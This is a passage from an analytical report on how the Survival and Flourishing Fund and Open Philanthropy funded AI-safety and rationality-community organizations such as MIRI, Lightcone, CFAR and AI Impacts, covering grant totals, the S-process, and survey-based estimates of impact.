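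Tallinn also paid only part of SFF's share for AI Impacts. The Future of Life Institute, which joined him as a funder of SFF's round in the second half of 2023, paid nearly half. Tallinn had already advanced $72,000 of his $179,000 as a speculation grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announcement.

Grace was one of the six recommenders in the 2021 round in which AI Impacts received $303,000. SFF's recusals should have kept her from judging her own group, but the other recommenders would have known they were assessing a colleague's work. Habryka sat on the same panel when LessWrong received $1,055,000.

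AI Impacts was still active in 2026, when SFF recommended its largest grant to the group so far. MIRI still hosts it, and Katja Grace's website describes it as a "long-running project". It continued its survey work at least through 2023, supported by $595,000 in grants across two years. It is unknown how many people it employs now or whether it cut staff after the 2023 grants ran out. The 2026 grant is its only known large one since 2023, so if Open Philanthropy has stopped giving, AI Impacts depends on SFF more than MIRI or Lightcone ever did.

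### Agent foundations outside MIRI

MIRI scaled back its mathematical research after 2020, and some of the remaining work on agent foundations is now done by very small groups or by one or two people on their own. SFF's 2025 round included several of them. It recommended $258,000 for John Wentworth's research and $230,000 for David Lorell's. SFF had already approved advances of $200,000 for Wentworth and $130,000 for Lorell, so about two-thirds of their combined money came through the quick process before the panels finished.

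The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) received recommendations of $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for a project on algorithm design. Ashgro, a charity that hosts small projects, receives AFFINE's money.

Orthogonal, another small research group, received more than any of these, but two years earlier. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants recommended $493,000 for it in two payments, of $438,000 and $55,000. SFF separately approved a $275,000 advance, called a speculation grant, which replaced the second payment under the round's rules. The total was therefore $713,000, not the $768,000 you get by adding the two published figures. Longterm Wiki's list of SFF grants includes a $55,000 grant to Orthogonal, apparently the replaced payment. Orthogonal isn't on SFF's 2025 list.

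Open Philanthropy has no known grants to Wentworth, Lorell, Orthogonal or AFFINE. Todd wrote in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy judged most agent foundations research to be below its funding bar. That suggests it never funded them, though some may have applied and been turned down.

SFF's role depended on whether the recipient had lost a large grant or never had one. A group that loses a large grant still has salaries and rent to cover, so a new donor has to pay for commitments that somebody else encouraged. A researcher who never had the grant already lives on a smaller budget, and SFF is deciding whether his work should expand. SFF replaced an earlier funder for CFAR, but it was probably more like the original funder for Wentworth or AFFINE. If it had turned them down, there would have been no withdrawal for anyone to notice.

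SFF hasn't restored the funding the field had when Open Philanthropy was supporting MIRI. In 2025 it recommended $732,000 for Wentworth, Lorell and AFFINE together. Two similar programs, the Eisenstat Research Program ($593,000) and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory ($140,000), which studies mathematical theories of agents, raise the total to about $1.47 million. That is about a third of the roughly $4.4 million a year that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI alone in 2020 and 2021. The comparison is loose, since MIRI spent some of that money on other things and other donors also support the smaller groups.

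The funding also comes from a few admirers. The three recommenders on the Freedom Track accounted for $391,000 of the $732,000, more than the six on the main panel. Mowshowitz, one of the three, has written that he still values agent foundations and other research outside the dominant approach. A different panel could easily have given much less.

### Looking for the organizations that closed

If the larger funder dropped ten groups and SFF rescued five, a history of only those five would make SFF look far more effective than it was. The groups that failed are harder to find because SFF's published lists of recommended grants leave out applicants that got nothing. Mowshowitz wrote that many of the good applicants in 2025 were growing beyond what SFF could support, so some worthwhile groups almost certainly got less money than they needed.

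The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, is a possible example. SFF's lists for the second half of 2023 and for 2025 don't include it, but SFF may have turned it down, or the group may have withdrawn or not applied in those rounds. It is also unknown whether Open Philanthropy ever funded it or turned it down, so its case can't show what happens to groups that both funders reject.

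Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. SFF had recommended $495,000 in 2021 for a collaboration between BERI and the institute. Because the institute belonged to a university, its survival didn't depend only on its donors, so its closure is poor evidence of how losing a grant affects an organization.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, is the clearest other case of a withdrawal. Open Philanthropy gave it an exit grant of $1,866,559 in October 2023, the same month as Lightcone's, and expected it to cover about a year of operations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. From the second half of 2023 through 2025, SFF and Lightspeed recommended or advanced about $2.4 million for the center and about $3 million for its political arm.

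The $2.4 million would last roughly 16 months at the rate implied by the exit grant. The center was still receiving SFF money in 2025, so it must have found other donors, cut its costs or both. It isn't part of the rationality community in the way CFAR is, but counting its political arm, it received about four times as much from SFF as CFAR did after CFAR's own exit grant.

Of the groups here, CFAR comes closest to a documented closure, and it had money when it stopped. Orthogonal may also have closed, but its absence from one list is weak evidence of that. So there is no good example of a group that lost its large funder, failed to get SFF's support and shut down for lack of money. Such groups probably exist, since small projects often end without an announcement, and anyone estimating how much SFF's decisions mattered should assume the known cases are the luckier ones.

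The table gives the larger funder's last known grant and what SFF has recommended since then, including Lightspeed's grants. Where no grant from Open Philanthropy is known, the SFF column includes everything found in the 2023 and 2025 rounds. The SFF totals are minimums.

| Organization | Last grant from the larger funder | SFF total since | Other main sources | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
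| CFAR | $375,000 in February 2020 for general support; $700,000 in August 2022 for SPARC | $1.36 million since February 2020 | Workshop fees, house rentals, a private donor | Running occasional workshops with part-time staff |
| AI Impacts | Probably $965,000 in August 2023 | $692,000 | Unknown | Active in 2026; staff numbers unknown |
| John Wentworth | None known | $258,000 | Unknown | Funded in 2025; unknown since |
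| David Lorell | None known | $230,000 | Unknown | Funded in 2025; unknown since |
| Orthogonal | None known | $713,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| AFFINE | None known | $244,000 | Unknown | Funded in 2025; unknown since |
| Center for AI Policy | Unknown | None found | Unknown | Unknown |
| Center for AI Safety, with its political arm | $1.87 million in October 2023 | $5.4 million | Unknown | Funded in 2025; unknown since |

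## How did the Survival and Flourishing Fund judge these organizations differently?

SFF supported several groups that had lost Open Philanthropy's funding or never had it. In 2025, about a fifth of SFF's money went to kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding or avoided. Tallinn's beliefs explain much of this. SFF's procedure also matters, because one enthusiastic evaluator can fund a group that the others don't support, and so does Tallinn's willingness to be publicly associated with unusual people and ideas.

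### What Tallinn wants to fund

Tallinn's first priority is reducing the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In a summary of Tallinn's website for possible applicants, Shapira (2026) describes two kinds of work that Tallinn wants to support.

Restrictive efforts would limit how companies develop AI. Tallinn's examples are certificates for large data centers, speed limits on training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), laws making developers liable for harm, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a machine, committees that could veto large deployments, and global off-switches.

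Constructive efforts assume that powerful AI may come anyway. They include tools that help groups think better together, medical uses of AI, safety guidelines stated in numbers that people can check, and hardware that shuts itself down or reports how it is being used. Tallinn also lists "protective moralities", moral ideas that might lead an uncontrollable AI to treat people well. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a separate grant round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are such controls built into AI hardware.

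Tallinn has long held the restrictive view. He discussed limits on computing power in a 2019 Palladium interview, *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*. At a 2026 panel, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, he named the "cut-throat race" among leading AI companies as the main danger and called for a slowdown. He added that investors like him now have little influence over these companies.

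Tallinn has written of extinction that "literally everyone under the age of 60 is personally at risk". A 59-year-old might live another 25 or 30 years, so Tallinn evidently thinks AI could kill everyone within a few decades, but he gives no probability there. Tallinn (2025) told a reader in *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* that his timelines, meaning his estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive, were "quite uncertain".

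Some people who share Tallinn's fears think his list is too mild. One critic told him that companies would influence or overrule a veto committee, as they had done with other supposedly independent boards, and that labels would put little pressure on them. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update.

### How Open Philanthropy's views compared

Open Philanthropy also thought AI could cause a catastrophe, so the two funders mainly disagreed about which work would help. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI is its fullest explanation of how it judged any of these groups. Its staff doubted that MIRI's research would help with systems built through deep learning and worried about how mainstream researchers saw MIRI.

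Those concerns make sense for a funder that hopes to make AI systems safer with the help of the researchers who build them, but they matter less to one that wants governments to limit what those researchers may do. Redwood Research's $36 million grant shows the same preference, since methods for controlling untrustworthy AI systems are useful mainly if companies keep building such systems. In Tallinn's terms this is constructive work, and SFF has funded Redwood too. The funders disagreed more about restrictive work and about old community institutions such as LessWrong that don't fit neatly into either category.

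Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, so those investments don't explain the difference. Critics have told Tallinn that a person worried about AI shouldn't finance an AI company. He has answered that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere and that he spends his returns on safety, and Moskovitz could give the same answer.

According to Longterm Wiki's copy of SFF's home page, the priorities of donors such as Tallinn play a "guiding role", but evaluators are free to support work outside them and sometimes do. Tallinn also gives money outside SFF's main rounds. He reported $51 million in grants for 2024, about twice the $24.0 million that the rounds distributed that year.

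### One strong supporter or a good average

Two funders whose evaluators have the same opinions can still make different grants if they use different procedures. Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $1 million, and a small research group asks for $300,000. Ana rates the group 10 out of 10 and Ben rates it 0.

A committee that averages scores and requires at least a 6 would decline the group, because its average is 5. Under the S-process, Ana can give the group $300,000 from her own share if she doesn't value anything else more, then spend her other $700,000 on her next choices. Ben doesn't have to contribute and can't block the grant.

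Now suppose both recommenders rate a second group 6. The committee would fund it, but the S-process would give it nothing if Ana and Ben can each find $1 million worth of applicants that they rate 7 or higher. So the S-process favors groups with a few strong admirers, and it can be worse than a committee for groups that everybody mildly likes. This is also how SFF could have a higher bar than Good Ventures, as Todd estimated, and still fund groups that Good Ventures had turned down.

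Open Philanthropy's old committee averaged its members' dollar votes, so one vote for $300,000 and one for nothing would have produced a $150,000 grant. Most of Open Philanthropy's grants, though, needed approval from both the staff and Good Ventures, so either could block one. At SFF, any one of a dozen people can start a grant, although Tallinn can still reduce it.

SFF says that its system favors applications that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Mowshowitz (2026) argues that big donors by default choose safe organizations that are easy to explain, rely on cautious intermediaries that all make the same mistakes, and miss small or strange opportunities. A process that needs only one supporter avoids some of these problems.

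A single SFF recommender can fund a harmful project even if all the others see the problem. Tallinn says recommenders often discuss whether a grant might do more harm than good. They can also publicly disown a recommendation. In 2025, one or more recommenders did this for two grants, $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology and $667,000 for the fertility company Ovelle Bio, but SFF still recommended both.

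Recommenders could also try to manipulate the S-process. If Ana expects a colleague to fund her favorite group, she can understate how much she values it and save her own money for something else. Mowshowitz admits that such tricks exist, but he thinks other recommenders would easily notice them and that SFF has been unusually good at shutting out people who try them.

### Who the evaluators were

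Three of the nine recommenders SFF named in 2025 clearly belong to the rationality community: Bourgon and Soares, who run MIRI, and Mowshowitz, who has written for the community for many years. Of the other six, Nathan Labenz hosts a podcast about AI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Irene Solaiman work on the ethics and social effects of AI. Bálint Gyevnár and Nell Watson also come from AI research and ethics. Three more evaluators were anonymous, so between three and six of the twelve came from the rationality community.

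Ó hÉigeartaigh used to run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded, according to the Manifold podcast episode *Jaan Tallinn*. Tallinn has said that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few people in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there. SFF's preference for these groups may therefore come partly from whom Tallinn happened to meet.

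The rationality community probably has more influence at the first stage, where "speculators" approve the quick grants that get an application evaluated. Shapira estimates that there are about 40 speculators with budgets of around $250,000 each, or roughly $10 million in total. He names eight, at least five of whom have close ties to the community (Yudkowsky, Soares, Critch, Habryka and Mowshowitz). These eight may not be typical, since he probably chose the best-known names.

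Speculators can give groups more money than the recommenders would. In 2025, seven groups received larger quick grants than the final round recommended, and they were allowed to keep the difference, $590,000 in all. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $235,000 in quick grants, though the recommenders thought it should have $85,000. SFF later gives larger budgets to speculators who pick well, which encourages them to back groups that the next panel will like. Speculators have to guess what that panel will think, because SFF changes its recommenders every round.

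### What the Freedom and Fairness tracks added

SFF created these two panels to bring in concerns besides extinction. The Freedom Track covers free speech, privacy, private property and the right of territories to govern themselves. The Fairness Track covers AI monopolies, discrimination, and giving people outside rich countries more say over the technology.

The panels funded applicants outside their subjects. Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, but across the whole round only $1.11 million went to applicants that had flagged only freedom. Applicants that flagged neither theme received $18.91 million. In practice, the tracks mostly gave six more people money to direct, and Tallinn trusted them to very different degrees. The average Freedom recommender directed about $4.7 million, the average Main Track recommender $2.5 million and the average Fairness recommender $600,000.

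Three applicants got money only from the Fairness panel: the AI & Democracy Foundation, Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, and a collaboration between BERI and a research center at Berkeley. Together they received $506,000, or 1.5 percent of the round. The Fairness recommenders therefore added views the others lacked, but Tallinn gave little money based on them.

The Freedom panel made a much bigger difference, especially to MIRI. Its three members accounted for $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000, or 97 percent. The six people on the Main Track gave MIRI only $46,000, partly because two of them were MIRI's leaders and couldn't judge it. Lightcone, by contrast, got 95 percent of its money from the Main Track and 2 percent from Freedom.

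Without the Freedom panel, MIRI would probably not have lost the full $1.56 million, because the Main Track members might have given more. Each recommender places less value on giving to a group once others have funded it. But the pattern suggests that a few people's opinions decided both grants. A slightly different panel could easily have offered MIRI several hundred thousand dollars instead of $1.6 million.

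### Where the 2025 money went

SFF recommended about $34 million for 89 organizations, by one published count. The official list now has 88 entries, and a few of them are separate projects of the same organization. By one person's classification, about 86 percent of the money went to AI and most of the rest to biosecurity. That person thinks SFF used to give a larger share to nuclear risk, general disaster resilience and other causes. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which plans for global food shortages, received $40,000 in 2025.

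Four of the five largest recommendations went to organizations that worry mainly about losing control of AI, or to the community around them. The largest, $2,035,000, was for the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to build more powerful AI and may lose control of it. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and argues for strict regulation, came second with $1,635,000. MIRI was third and Lightcone fifth. The exception, in fourth place, was SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to make dangerous viruses harder to obtain.

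The table counts grants for work the larger funder had left or avoided. It includes the rationality institutions that Good Ventures had dropped, organizations that do agent foundations research, right-leaning think tanks, and organizations that argue mainly for strict limits on AI. Each entry is counted once, at its full amount, including matching pledges that the recipient might never collect. MIRI fits three of the four categories but is listed only under its own name. The "average" column shows the money directed by a simulated recommender, which SFF's software creates by averaging everyone's curves.

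| Work | Recommended | From Main Track | From Freedom Track | From the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 |
| Lightcone | $1,311,000 | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $40,000 |
| Agent foundations: Eisenstat, Wentworth, Lorell, AFFINE and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $1,465,000 | $529,000 | $657,000 | $279,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank | $777,000 | $402,000 | $355,000 | $21,000 |
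| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | $958,000 | $584,000 | $93,000 |
| Total | $6,795,000 | $3,180,000 | $3,183,000 | $433,000 |

(Rows may not add up exactly because SFF rounds its figures.)

The total is just under 20 percent of the round. The three Fairness panel members, out of SFF's twelve recommenders, gave these groups nothing, which suggests that SFF does not have a single point of view.

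The 20 percent figure depends on which organizations count as avoided. Good Ventures is on record as leaving the rationality community and many right-leaning think tanks, but there is no similar record for the AI Policy Institute. Without the institute, the share would be 15 percent. Adding the AI Futures Project and Palisade Research, which runs experiments that show AI systems behaving dangerously, would raise it to 29 percent. Neither seems to belong in the stricter count, because Open Philanthropy funded forecasting and experiments of these kinds elsewhere.

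The count also leaves out think tanks outside the United States. There, the think tanks themselves had the reluctance that Todd described. SFF gave $565,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain and $311,000 to SaferAI in France. Such groups may find it easier to accept a grant from an Estonian donor.

### Groups that both funders support

SFF also recommended at least $2.9 million in 2025 for organizations that Open Philanthropy has supported. This included $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which does policy research and trains people for policy careers; $919,000 for FAR AI, a technical safety nonprofit; $1,022,000 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center; and $289,000 for the MATS training program.

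The Center for AI Safety is a less clear example. SFF recommended about $1.06 million for it and its political arm in 2025, two years after Open Philanthropy gave it an exit grant. It is one of the groups the larger funder left, but it isn't in the table because its work doesn't fit any of the four descriptions well.

SFF supported GovAI and FAR AI on unusual terms. Nearly all of GovAI's money, $696,000, was a matching pledge that paid 25 cents for every dollar from other donors, so GovAI would have to raise about $2.8 million elsewhere to collect it all. FAR AI would have to raise slightly more. The S-process software favors such terms, and an organization with several large donors can easily accept them. A group that has just lost its main donor would find that much harder, although Lightcone also chose the 25-cent rate.

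Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a simulation of how recommenders would have distributed an extra $5 million or $15 million. With an extra $15 million, METR would have received another $1,210,000, the biosecurity group SecureBio $950,000, the Center for AI Safety's political arm $840,000, and FAR AI $610,000.

MIRI would have received only $160,000 and the Foundation for American Innovation $230,000. The charity that handles the AI Policy Institute's money would have received $70,000, possibly for a different project. Recommenders seem to have thought that MIRI and the institute already had most of the money they could use well. A larger SFF would therefore give much of its extra money to organizations that a cautious foundation could also support, rather than only to the groups that Good Ventures had dropped.

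SFF left small amounts out of the simulation, and it had to guess how Tallinn would divide the last $10 million among recommenders because he had stated his preferences only for the first $5 million.

### Belief, procedure and reputation

The average column helps to separate these causes. The simulated average should also have funded work that SFF's recommenders as a group liked more than Open Philanthropy did, but given little to work that only one or two of them liked.

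Agent foundations received 7.8 percent of the $3.58 million that the average directed, compared with 4.3 percent of all the money in the round. Main Track and Freedom recommenders both supported it. The best explanation is that the funders held different beliefs about the research, since Open Philanthropy judged most of it to be below its bar and SFF's evaluators, on the whole, didn't.

MIRI got nothing from the average, though it was the third-largest recipient in the round. Its grant depended on a few strong supporters, which makes it the best example of how the procedure matters. The average is an imperfect test, however, because it takes its turn like any other recommender and may have given MIRI nothing because the Freedom panel had already given it enough. The software may also have lowered the average unfairly if it handled conflicts of interest by counting Bourgon and Soares as giving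 MIRI zero.

Lightcone also got little from the average, but it needed SFF mainly because it lost its chance of a renewal when Moskovitz didn't want responsibility for the community. The Foundation for American Innovation was in a similar position. Good Ventures had ruled out many right-leaning groups, seemingly more because of politics and association than because of the quality of their work.

Tallinn accepts associations of this kind more readily. His name appears next to every grant in the 2025 list, including $100,000 for the Open Memetics Institute and $340,000 for the Vitalism Charity Project, which promotes work against aging. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also opened separate rounds for animal welfare and "human self-enhancement", each expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million. SFF especially wants research on raising human intelligence, so that people can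 keep up with AI. Good Ventures had stopped funding parts of animal welfare and, according to readers of its announcement, gene editing. Recommendations from both rounds are due by the end of November 2026, so it isn't yet clear how much SFF will spend on those subjects.

The S-process may also make these associations easier for Tallinn to bear, because he can truthfully say that a panel chose a group and that he doesn't personally vouch for it. Moskovitz, whom people in San Francisco had already blamed for a grantee's politics, rejected this defense in 2024.

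Grouping the table's rows by main cause gives a rough breakdown of the $6.8 million. Belief accounts for about 46 percent (agent foundations and the AI Policy Institute), tolerance of reputational risk for about 31 percent (Lightcone and the Foundation for American Innovation), and procedure for about 24 percent (MIRI).

MIRI is the hardest to classify. The Freedom recommenders who funded it presumably believed in its campaign to stop the development of superintelligent AI, which is close to the restrictive work that Tallinn puts first. Counting MIRI under belief would raise that category's share to 69 percent and leave nothing for procedure, which seems too strong because most of the evaluators who were free to judge MIRI gave it little or nothing. Good Ventures' refusal to fund the rationality community would also have ruled out a grant to MIRI, whatever anyone thought of its work.

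## What did the surviving organizations produce, and was it worth the money?

LessWrong did well in the surveys that Open Philanthropy used to help judge its grants, and CFAR did worse. The last of those surveys was in 2023, so they don't cover *AI 2027* or MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both of which Lightcone later helped publish. They reached large audiences, *AI 2027* at low cost, but it is much less clear whether the attention did any good.

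### The 2020 survey

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people working on AI safety, biosecurity and similar problems what had most increased the good they could do. Rose, the grantmaker who worked on several of Lightcone's grants, ran the survey with a colleague, Claire Zabel. Advisors in each field recommended people whose careers looked especially valuable. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offering each $200 for perhaps three hours of questions, and 217 answered. Some of the advisors worked at organizations listed in the survey, which Open Philanthropy acknowledged could bias the results.

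Participants rated 34 influences, including organizations, books and websites. According to Rose's post on the scoring, an influence earned one point if it had "slightly helped" a participant, three if it had "helped" and ten if it had "helped a lot". Harmful influences lost points on the same scale. Open Philanthropy then multiplied each score by a weight for how much good it expected the participant's career to do. The committee that had set the size of MIRI's last two grants helped choose the weights.

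Suppose a senior researcher with a weight of 90 and a student with a weight of 10 both say a website helped them a lot. The website earns 900 points from the researcher and 100 from the student. If it cost $46,000 to run, each point cost $46.

Open Philanthropy didn't want to rank organizations publicly, but it shared some cost figures with Lightcone, which published them in its 2024 appeal to donors.

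| Organization | Cost per weighted impact point |
|---|---|
| SPARC, the summer program for high school students | $9 |
| LessWrong, since its relaunch in 2017 | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours, the careers charity | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

LessWrong's cost per point was about half that of 80,000 Hours and a sixth that of CFAR. A website can serve one more reader almost for free, while CFAR had to house and teach everyone who came to a workshop. The estimate understates SPARC's cost because it doesn't count the time of the volunteers who did most of the work. The table is also incomplete. Open Philanthropy chose organizations partly by how easy their budgets were to find, and Lightcone Infrastructure removed one that had ranked below LessWrong after that organization asked it to.

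LessWrong looked less impressive before its results were divided by cost. Rose put it in a second tier with CFAR and OpenAI, because all three did very well on some measures and much worse on others. The first tier included 80,000 Hours, university groups and Yudkowsky's writing, which participants were asked to rate separately from LessWrong.

SPARC and LessWrong had the lowest cost per unit of impact in the table, and Good Ventures later stopped funding both. That fits Moskovitz's account of his reasons, which weren't about value for money. CFAR's poor result can't explain its exit grant, because the grant came about seven months before the survey began.

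The survey has a serious gap. Open Philanthropy only asked people who had ended up doing work it admired, so it probably missed anyone whom LessWrong or CFAR had driven away from AI safety. Even among those who stayed, organizations and writings linked to the rationality community drew negative reactions more often than others did, though some scored well.

The weights also depend on Open Philanthropy's opinion of which careers are valuable. OpenAI scored much better with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Someone who thinks OpenAI is making the world more dangerous, as many of MIRI's supporters do, might subtract some of those points. LessWrong's score could also change, depending on how many of the people it helped had gone to work at AI companies.

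### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023 with about 350 participants. It asked about many influences by name, then asked each person to choose the four that mattered most. It told Lightcone how many people chose each influence, rounded to the nearest five, and Lightcone divided these counts by its own rough estimates of what the organizations had spent between 2020 and early 2023.

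| Influence | Mentions | Estimated annual budget | Mentions per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6M | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5M | 5 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6M | 3.6 |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3M | 6.8 |

Lightcone narrowly ranked first in mentions per $1 million. Its 55 mentions are the sum of two rounded numbers, 40 for LessWrong and 15 for everything else, so the true count could be as low as 51. Lightcone would then have about 6.3 mentions per $1 million, slightly fewer than 80,000 Hours. Habryka called the calculation "an abuse of numbers" and claimed only that Lightcone was competitive with the best alternatives, which seems right.

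Both surveys measure average returns, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. Rose guessed that returns diminish perhaps three to ten times more steeply at LessWrong than at many other grantees, though he called the number "very made-up". If LessWrong's next dollar did a fifth as much good as its average dollar, a point would cost $230 instead of $46, and 80,000 Hours would be the better choice unless its own returns were also falling quickly.

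Still, the surveys are the best evidence that any of these organizations was worth the money. Rose didn't worry much about a few people distorting the result, because he thought the samples were large enough. The survey evidence is strongest for LessWrong, and it can't be used to judge what Lightcone or MIRI did in 2025.

### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario, and Lightcone Infrastructure designed the website and its presentation. In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone reported about 5 million visitors and 10 million page views since April, and guessed that around 100 million people had read or watched something about the scenario elsewhere. The two most popular YouTube videos on the scenario had about 9 million and 4 million views. Hundreds of news stories covered the scenario, and the US vice president read it.

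Readers spent 745,423 hours on the site, or about nine minutes per visitor, so many probably read only part of it. The two organizations spent roughly $750,000 on the project, about $1 per hour of reading. Lightcone published these figures while it was asking for donations, but even a large error wouldn't make the project expensive.

The value of an hour of reading is harder to estimate. Habryka compared the site with 80,000 Hours, which uses hours of engagement to judge its work. That organization had reported 578,733 hours on a budget of about $15 million a year, so he suggested that a donor who thinks 80,000 Hours is good value should have been willing to pay $15 million for *AI 2027*. But 80,000 Hours tries to get people to change careers, and an hour spent considering a new job may do more than an hour spent reading a scenario. Its budget also pays for more than its online content.

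Advertising prices don't settle the question either, because they give values a thousand times apart. Habryka estimated that buying 10 million page views through online ads would cost about $20 million, while showing ads on the site would have earned about $20,000.

Lightcone claimed about 30 percent of the credit for *AI 2027* and gave the rest to the AI Futures Project and Scott Alexander. In a footnote, Lightcone acknowledged that the AI Futures Project's estimates of Lightcone's share were closer to 15 percent. Lightcone argued that its design had greatly increased the scenario's reach and that no other team could have designed it as well. Several groups later asked Lightcone for similar websites, which is some evidence for the second claim.

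The difference matters to Lightcone's donors. Habryka used the 80,000 Hours comparison to argue that *AI 2027* alone justified Lightcone's budget two or three times over. Lightcone's share of $15 million would be $4.5 million at 30 percent but $2.25 million at 15 percent, slightly more than the $2 million it needed from donors for 2026. Those donors helped pay for the scenario, because the AI Futures Project, SFF's largest grantee in 2025, had paid Lightcone about $100,000, less than Lightcone spent on salaries for the work.

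Habryka thinks the scenario's timelines are too short and its more hopeful ending is "hilariously over-optimistic". He believes the scenario probably did a lot of good anyway, because there is so little detailed writing about what the future may look like. One of his colleagues was unsure whether its effect was good or bad, and expected the planned sequel to be more clearly good.

### The MIRI book and a report for Democrats

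*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller. Lightcone worked on the website and marketing, charged less than it could have earned elsewhere, and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the publisher to change the cover. Habryka gave Lightcone about 7 percent of the credit for the book's impact. He thought the book had reached fewer people than *AI 2027* but explained the danger more accurately.

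The book became a bestseller, but that doesn't show that it persuaded the people who bought it. One reader of Lightcone's appeal called the book "fearmongering" and thought it had done more harm than good. Some of the new donors to MIRI's winter fundraiser may have given because of the book, but MIRI was also asking for money more actively than it had in years.

Lightcone also built a website in one week for *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the Democratic Party to move toward voters' views on many issues. It received millions of views and a lot of press coverage. Habryka thought Lightcone deserved about 35 percent of the credit and that better American government would improve humanity's chances. The report's writers paid the market rate, so Lightcone's donors probably didn't subsidize the work.

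Some of Lightcone's supporters disliked the project. One, who had given $100,000 the year before, decided not to give again, partly because he had little enthusiasm for the Democrats or for campaigns to influence opinion. He pointed out that the report's website thanked many people but not Lightcone. Another supporter worried that the project would alienate people on the far left and the center right.

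### LessWrong and Lighthaven

Lightcone reported that LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors in 2025 as in 2024, and about 65 percent more visits and page views. It warned that visits by AI programs had probably made the growth look about twice as large as it was. The totals it gave a year apart suggest even slower growth, from about 3 million visitors and 20 million page views to 4.2 million and 22 million, although the earlier numbers were rounded and may have been counted differently.

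Traffic depends heavily on events outside Lightcone's control. Many of the site's measures peaked in 2023, after ChatGPT came out and Yudkowsky wrote an article about AI in *Time*. The number of new posts has more than tripled, but many contain AI-generated text that breaks the site's rules, and Habryka has spent much of his time on moderation.

Lightcone had more control over Inkhaven, a program in which 41 writers came to Lighthaven in November 2025 and published something every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, and their posts there averaged 50 points in readers' votes, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's. Inkhaven cost Lightcone about $50,000 after fees and sponsorships, mostly in lost rent from other customers, or roughly $240 per LessWrong post.

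Other organizations run most events at Lighthaven. Lightcone's own conference, LessOnline, attracted more than 600 people in 2025 and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. The 360 people who filled out its feedback form rated the venue 9.1 out of 10 on average.

Lightcone's way of setting prices can also be used to estimate what the campus is worth to its customers. In 2024, customers said they would pay, on average, up to twice what their event cost Lightcone to host. At a price halfway between that cost and the customer's maximum, the value is a third higher than the revenue. Revenue of $3.1 million in 2025 would therefore mean about $4.1 million in value, more than the $3.6 million that the campus cost with interest.

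This is stronger evidence than the traffic figures because customers had to pay based on their answers. They had a reason to name a low figure, so the true value may be higher. But the answers only measure what the campus is worth to its customers, and a donor who sees little value in their events shouldn't count that value as a benefit to the world.

Lightcone also counts among its achievements its work on the S-process, which has distributed more than $100 million. Habryka's best guess is that this work doubled the good the money did, and he is more confident that it added at least 20 to 30 percent. That would make the work one of the most valuable things Lightcone has done. There is no good way to check these estimates, because nobody knows which groups the donors would have supported without it.

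### Did Lightcone respect its donors' wishes?

Mikhail Samin, who had once donated to Lightcone, publicly recommended against giving it money. His main complaint was that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken at a conference at Lighthaven, Lightcone's campus. Samin knew people who regretted donating because they had thought they were supporting a place that helped protect humanity, and he said Lightcone was willing to rent the campus to companies building dangerous AI.

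Habryka replied that he chooses customers largely by whether their work seems valuable, and that he charges more when he thinks an event could do harm. He would probably give Google DeepMind's safety team a discount, charge Anthropic's a little extra and charge an OpenAI team working on more powerful AI much more. He refused to exclude people for disagreeing with him, because Lighthaven and LessWrong exist for open discussion. He argued that banning Altman would have meant interfering with another organization's choice of speakers, and that many people have good reasons to want to talk to Altman.

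Samin then quoted a 2024 comment in which Habryka wrote that he would rent to AI companies' teams for a fair price "and maybe somewhat more as a tax". In 2025 Habryka wrote that the premiums could be "enormous". He said his policy hadn't changed and that he had explained it several times. The two statements about price are compatible, since the premium depends on the event, but a donor who had read only the first would reasonably have expected him to resist AI companies less.

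The written record supports Samin's complaint that the policy was hard for donors to see, but not his description of Lighthaven as an impartial venue. Lightcone did include his recommendation against it in its 2025 appeal. Samin also accused Habryka of putting personal conflicts ahead of shared goals, which is much harder for outsiders to judge because it depends largely on private conversations.

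### Does LessWrong cost too much?

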